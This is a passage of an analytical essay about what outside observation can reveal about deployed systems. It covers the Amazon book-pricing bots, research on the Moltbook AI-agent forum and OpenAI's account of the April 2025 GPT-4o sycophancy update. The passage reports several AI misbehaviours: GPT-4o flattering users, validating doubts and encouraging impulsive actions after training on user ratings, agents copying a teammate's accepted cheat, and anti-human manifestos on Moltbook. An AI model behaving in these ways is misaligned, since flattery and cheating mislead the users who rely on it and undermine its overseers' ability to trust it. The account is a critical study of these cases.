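The proposal is about internal processing, but these measurements use only inputs and outputs. They may not distinguish a changing rule from a fixed one, because a fixed rule with enough memory can imitate a changing one. The third device is an example. Its sensitivity and baseline are two extra numbers that follow fixed equations, so they could equally be called memory, which would put the device in class II.

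The same choice arises with neural networks. Kagan and colleagues list recurrent networks, which carry activations forward from one step to the next, as class III. The Sokoban agent is a recurrent network, but its weights don't change while it plays. If the weights are the rule and the activations are memory, it belongs in class II and fails the test, even though it forms plans and acts on them. If its changing activations count as part of the rule, it passes, but so does the adjustable memristor, which forms no plans.

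## What observation of deployed systems has shown

Someone watching a system in public use usually can't open it, reset it or choose its inputs, but the outputs are sometimes enough to show how it works. In April 2011 Amazon listed two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, at more than $1.7 million each. About ten days later one of them cost $23,698,655.93.

### Two multiplications and a $23.7 million book

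Michael Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes following the prices after a colleague tried to buy a copy for their laboratory. Two sellers' programs were setting them:

1. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's.
2. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

Each full cycle multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684, so they grew by nearly 27 per cent a day and doubled about every three days. On the second day of watching, bordeebook's price reached $3,536,675.57. Eight more cycles give about $23,698,700, within $50 of the peak. At the same rate, a copy priced at $135 would have taken about 51 days to reach the peak.

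The price that startled people came from plain exponential growth, like compound interest. The growth was easy to predict, had little structure and computed nothing of interest, so it wasn't complex in any of the three senses. Whether the price rose or fell depended only on whether the two factors multiplied to more than 1. If bordeebook had added 0.1 per cent instead of 27, the same two programs would have slowly lowered the price.

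Eisen never saw the programs and could only guess at the sellers' reasons. Perhaps profnath had a copy and wanted to undercut bordeebook slightly, while bordeebook had none and needed a margin to buy one if someone ordered it. The two factors also did not predict the end of the price rise. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because a person had noticed. Bordeebook's program then applied the same factor as before and set its price at $134.97.

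### What people saw on Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is a forum modelled on Reddit where only AI agents are supposed to post. Most use OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer. A scheduler called the heartbeat wakes the agent at intervals. The agent then downloads a checklist from Moltbook and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. Its owner can also write files that describe its personality and tell it at any time to post something.

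*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) covers the site's first nine days, when 27,269 agents wrote 137,485 posts. The agents discussed government, trade and their own consciousness, and some published manifestos against humanity. A religion called Crustafarianism gained five tenets, a lobster god and a doctrine of consciousness as moulting. Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity", and Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, compared it to science fiction.

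The figures were more modest than these reports suggest. Crustafarianism's own forum had 153 posts and 51 subscribers. Of all posts, 0.47 per cent were anti-human and 9.92 per cent were pro-human. Zhang and colleagues identified themes by keyword, so their 99,952 mentions of governance show what agents wrote about, not that any institution worked. There was also little back-and-forth between agents. Nearly 89 per cent of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and only 4.1 per cent of the pairs who interacted did so in both directions.

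If an agent on Moltbook announces a new religion, its owner may have asked for it, or the agent may have taken the idea from a suggestion in Moltbook's files or from other agents' posts. An experimenter could separate these explanations by removing the owner's prompt, the platform's suggestion or the other posts, one at a time, and checking whether the religion still appeared. Nobody outside Moltbook could do that, so researchers looked for traces of each cause in the public record. The agent's training is another possible source, since two copies of Claude left to talk can drift into spiritual language without any of these influences.

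### Looking for human prompting in the timing of posts

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to use the timing of posts to detect when owners had prompted their agents. An agent on a schedule should post at regular intervals, whereas a person will prompt it at irregular times. For each account with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their average. This ratio, the coefficient of variation, is 0 for perfectly even intervals and 1, on average, for events that happen at random at a steady rate.

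| Coefficient | How Li interprets it | Share of classified accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

Only 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts had posted often enough to classify, so the ones that looked autonomous were less than 3 per cent of the total. Li also had no accounts whose prompting was known, and so couldn't check the thresholds against the truth. Shifting them by 0.1 made little difference to the main patterns, but a bigger problem is that an agent nobody prompts can fall into any of the three groups:

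| Agent that nobody prompts | Coefficient | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Posts every four hours without fail | 0 | Autonomous |
| Checks every four hours and posts at half of its checks, at random | 0.71 | Unclear |
| Posts every four hours for four days, then every half hour for five | 1.2 | Human-influenced |
| Posts ten times at four-hour intervals, then once more after a 68-hour outage | 1.9 | Human-influenced |

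For an agent that posts at a random fraction q of its checks, the coefficient is √(1 − q), so the agent would have to post at more than three-quarters of its checks to count as autonomous.

The last two agents in the table faced conditions that really occurred. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found from archived copies of Moltbook's files that the platform changed the interval between checks from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of the fourteen days Li studied. A security breach had also taken the site offline on 31 January. Li calls this a 44-hour shutdown, but the stated start and end are about 68 hours apart. Li's method, as described, removes only intervals shorter than one second, so the outage apparently counted as an interval between posts. Even a 44-hour gap would give the last agent a coefficient of about 1.6.

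Li's main check on the method uses the same outage. Every account had to log in again afterwards, which needed its owner's help. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall, and Li concludes that human-operated agents came back first. But any account that had posted before the outage had a long gap in its record, which would make its timing look irregular. Accounts that joined later had no such gap and lowered the overall figure. Elsewhere, Li writes that the scheduled agents resumed before the human operators did, which contradicts the conclusion.

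If timing and content both revealed human prompting, accounts with irregular timing should also have more promotional language and more signs of completing an assigned task. Li found no significant association between timing and content (P = 0.20, with a strength of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1). Timing was no more closely related to the characteristics of the owners' Twitter accounts. Li attributes this to each signal picking up a different kind of human involvement, but the result fits equally well if one or more of the signals don't measure human involvement at all.

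Zerhoudi and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from irregular timing, which they found in 99 of the 100 most active accounts still posting near the end of their study. They took the rapid bursts and long pauses as a sign of automatic scripts, since one account had acted 58,995 times with a typical gap of 0.012 seconds. They included comments and Li did not, so the measurements aren't identical. Still, a burst of activity can come from a person or a script, and the coefficient doesn't distinguish between them.

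Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, which they take as indirect evidence that people were running most agents interactively. But OpenClaw runs on the owner's machine, so if many owners shut their laptops at night, unprompted agents would show the same daily pattern.

Even a good timing test would miss much of the human input, because an owner can write an agent's opinions into its files once and leave it to post on schedule for weeks. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes such agents as closer to programmable personas than to independent actors. An agent's apparent independence can also come from an instruction. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces a Moltbook agent's file that grants it "FULL autonomy" and includes the advice "Take initiative; better to engage than stay silent." Someone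 who saw only the agent's posts might take its initiative for a trait of the model.

### Where the viral posts came from

Li traced each of six themes covered in the press back to the first post containing certain keywords. None of those posts came from an account with clearly autonomous timing.

| Theme | Timing of the first account | Fall in share of posts after the outage | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
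| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Hostility to humans | Unclear (0.88) | 7.2-fold | Human |
| "My human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

This is much weaker evidence than it sounds. Li could classify only four of the six accounts, and the chance that four classified accounts picked at random would include none that looked autonomous is 0.847⁴, or about 51 per cent. Accounts that looked autonomous posted roughly twice as often as human-influenced ones, which lowers the figure somewhat, but the result would still be unremarkable.

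The falls after the outage aren't reliable evidence of a human cause either. Li treats a fall of more than twofold as a sign that people had been keeping a theme going. But "my human" fell almost fourfold, and Li attributes that phrase to Moltbook's documentation, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with.

A keyword search may also find the wrong origin. The search terms for consciousness included "existence" and "awareness", and the first match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li thinks the sophistication of this post and the absurd humour of the first Crustafarian post point to human authors, but a language model could easily have written both.

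The evidence of human manipulation is much stronger for comments. Four accounts wrote 32.4 per cent of all the comments in Li's first ten days, almost all of them on 5 February. When two of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Independent agents would be very unlikely to comment so close together so often, so the accounts probably shared an operator or script.

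Three of those accounts also wrote three of the four highest-scoring posts that Zhang and colleagues list, with titles such as "Awakening to Autonomy" and scores of up to 730,708. Another post on the site contained working code for casting many votes at once, so the scores are poor evidence that thousands of agents admired these calls for liberation.

Even the number of people involved is uncertain. Li cites the security company Wiz, which found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 106,916 linked Twitter accounts, nearly all with exactly one agent. The two counts cover different groups, since many registered agents may never have been linked to an owner. One person can also open several Twitter accounts. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as numbered names and duplicate posts, in 13.7 per cent of agents.

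### What the platform's own files explain

Moltbook's files were public, so researchers could compare them with what agents did. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 41 archived copies and identified six changes between 31 January and early March. In one of their clearest findings, 63.4 per cent of posts went to "general", one of the site's 5,400 forums and the only one named in the files' posting examples. Those examples could explain the concentration even if the agents had no preference for that forum.

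When Moltbook limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, the average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. After a redesign of the checklist around 1 March, which included an instruction not to post merely because time had passed, posts per day fell by 48 per cent.

These comparisons have no control group, and volume on the site was swinging widely for other reasons. On 14 February, for example, Moltbook added a rule against promoting cryptocurrency in the general forum. Such posts fell by 83 per cent, from 24,055 a day to 4,167. But their share of the forum fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 per cent, because all other posts there fell by about 79 per cent too, so most of the drop can't be attributed to the rule.

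Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents carry out the steps on their checklist and ignore general advice. The files had long recommended upvoting, yet 97.3 per cent of comments received no upvotes. Making upvoting an explicit step raised the share of comments with upvotes only from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent. The redesigned checklist also made replying to comments on one's own posts the top priority, but over the next four days agents took part in their own threads no more than before. Four days may have been too short to see a change, but the result is evidence against explaining all of the agents' behaviour by the checklist.

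### Whether the agents changed one another

If Moltbook's culture came from interaction, what agents read or how others received their posts should have affected what they wrote next. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested this in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* They divided each agent's posts into groups of ten and used embeddings to measure whether the next ten were closer in meaning to the most upvoted posts of the previous group than to the least upvoted. For comparison, they repeated the calculation with the votes shuffled at random. The two results were almost the same, so agents showed no general tendency to write more of what others had liked.

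A second test compared the 20 posts an agent made before commenting on an item with the 20 it made after. On average, the later posts were about as similar in meaning to the item as the earlier ones. Random items from the same day that the agent had not commented on gave much the same result.

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that agents respond strongly to social rewards. They compared how closely the posts of 9,214 agents matched the agents' self-descriptions before and after each agent's most upvoted post. The match was worse afterwards for 71 per cent of agents, and the average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256.

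The two studies measure slightly different things, since an agent can move away from its description without moving towards what was popular. Feng and colleagues' result is also much harder to interpret, because they also found that agents' posts and comments drift from their descriptions over time anyway. Later posts would therefore tend to match less well whatever had happened in between. Splitting each agent's history at a random post would show how much of the fall to expect without any reward, but they don't report this comparison.

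The collection dates may also matter. More than half of the posts in Feng and colleagues' data were near-identical commands for creating a digital token, most of them posted on or after 9 February. An agent that began posting these commands would drift sharply from its description, whether or not anyone had upvoted its posts. Li and colleagues stopped collecting data on 8 February and removed posts repeated word for word more than 1,000 times.

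Some evidence suggests that agents react to what they read. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the token commands in forums devoted to other subjects. About a third were complaints, including some in forums that the commands had never reached. The complaints were about something that was really happening on the site, though owners may have prompted some of them. Replies were also more often hostile when the original post was hostile (13.7 per cent against 3.6 per cent), but a contentious topic could have produced both, so the hostility did not necessarily spread from post to reply.

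The lack of lasting influence may be due more to how the agents were run than to what they could do. In Vaid's experiments, agents readily copied a teammate's accepted cheat when they could see the record. Until March, the Moltbook checklist did not include looking for replies to one's own posts, and an agent can't adapt to votes it never sees. Li and colleagues also published 45 posts asking agents to name influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received references to real accounts or posts.

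Agents' posts might also influence future models that train on them. Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) released a cleaned dataset of 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments in *The Moltbook Files*, and trained a version of the open model Qwen2.5 on the posts. Its score on a test of truthfulness fell from 36.6 to 18.7 per cent with the heaviest training. The same amount of Reddit text lowered the score to 21.4 per cent, and with the lightest training Reddit lowered it slightly more than Moltbook did. Most of the loss therefore had little to do with agents having written the posts.

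*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a population of agents is a society only if the decisions are mainly the agents' own. Otherwise, it suggests, the society may be one of the people who operate the agents. Moltbook's public posts aren't enough to determine which description fits. Outsiders lacked the owners' prompts and personality files, reliable information about which model ran each agent, and a record of what each agent had read before it wrote. Researchers could fit the majority-force curve to laboratory groups because they knew exactly what every agent had seen. With complete logs from a sample of willing Moltbook owners, they could have tested Li's timing method directly, and would probably have learned more than from another million public posts.

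### Why ChatGPT began to flatter its users

Developers have some evidence that outsiders lack, as one case shows. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the model had become sycophantic, praising poor ideas and agreeing too readily. OpenAI found that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, and on 28 April began restoring the previous version of the model.

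OpenAI gave its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believed that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

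A modest change to the rewards used in training can therefore alter a model's manner across very different conversations. OpenAI's account explains the behaviour without assuming that the model had learned to win people over deliberately, though someone reading the transcripts might have supposed this. The account doesn't describe what changed inside the network.

OpenAI's own tests had not caught the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a trial of the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks and released the new version anyway.

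By comparing old and new replies, users could establish that ChatGPT had changed, but not whether the cause was a new system prompt, new training or ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, which OpenAI thought had made the flattery worse in some cases. OpenAI knew what it had changed, but offered only an early assessment that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, may have combined to cause the problem. Measuring how much each change contributed would require training versions of the model with and without it, and OpenAI published no such comparison.
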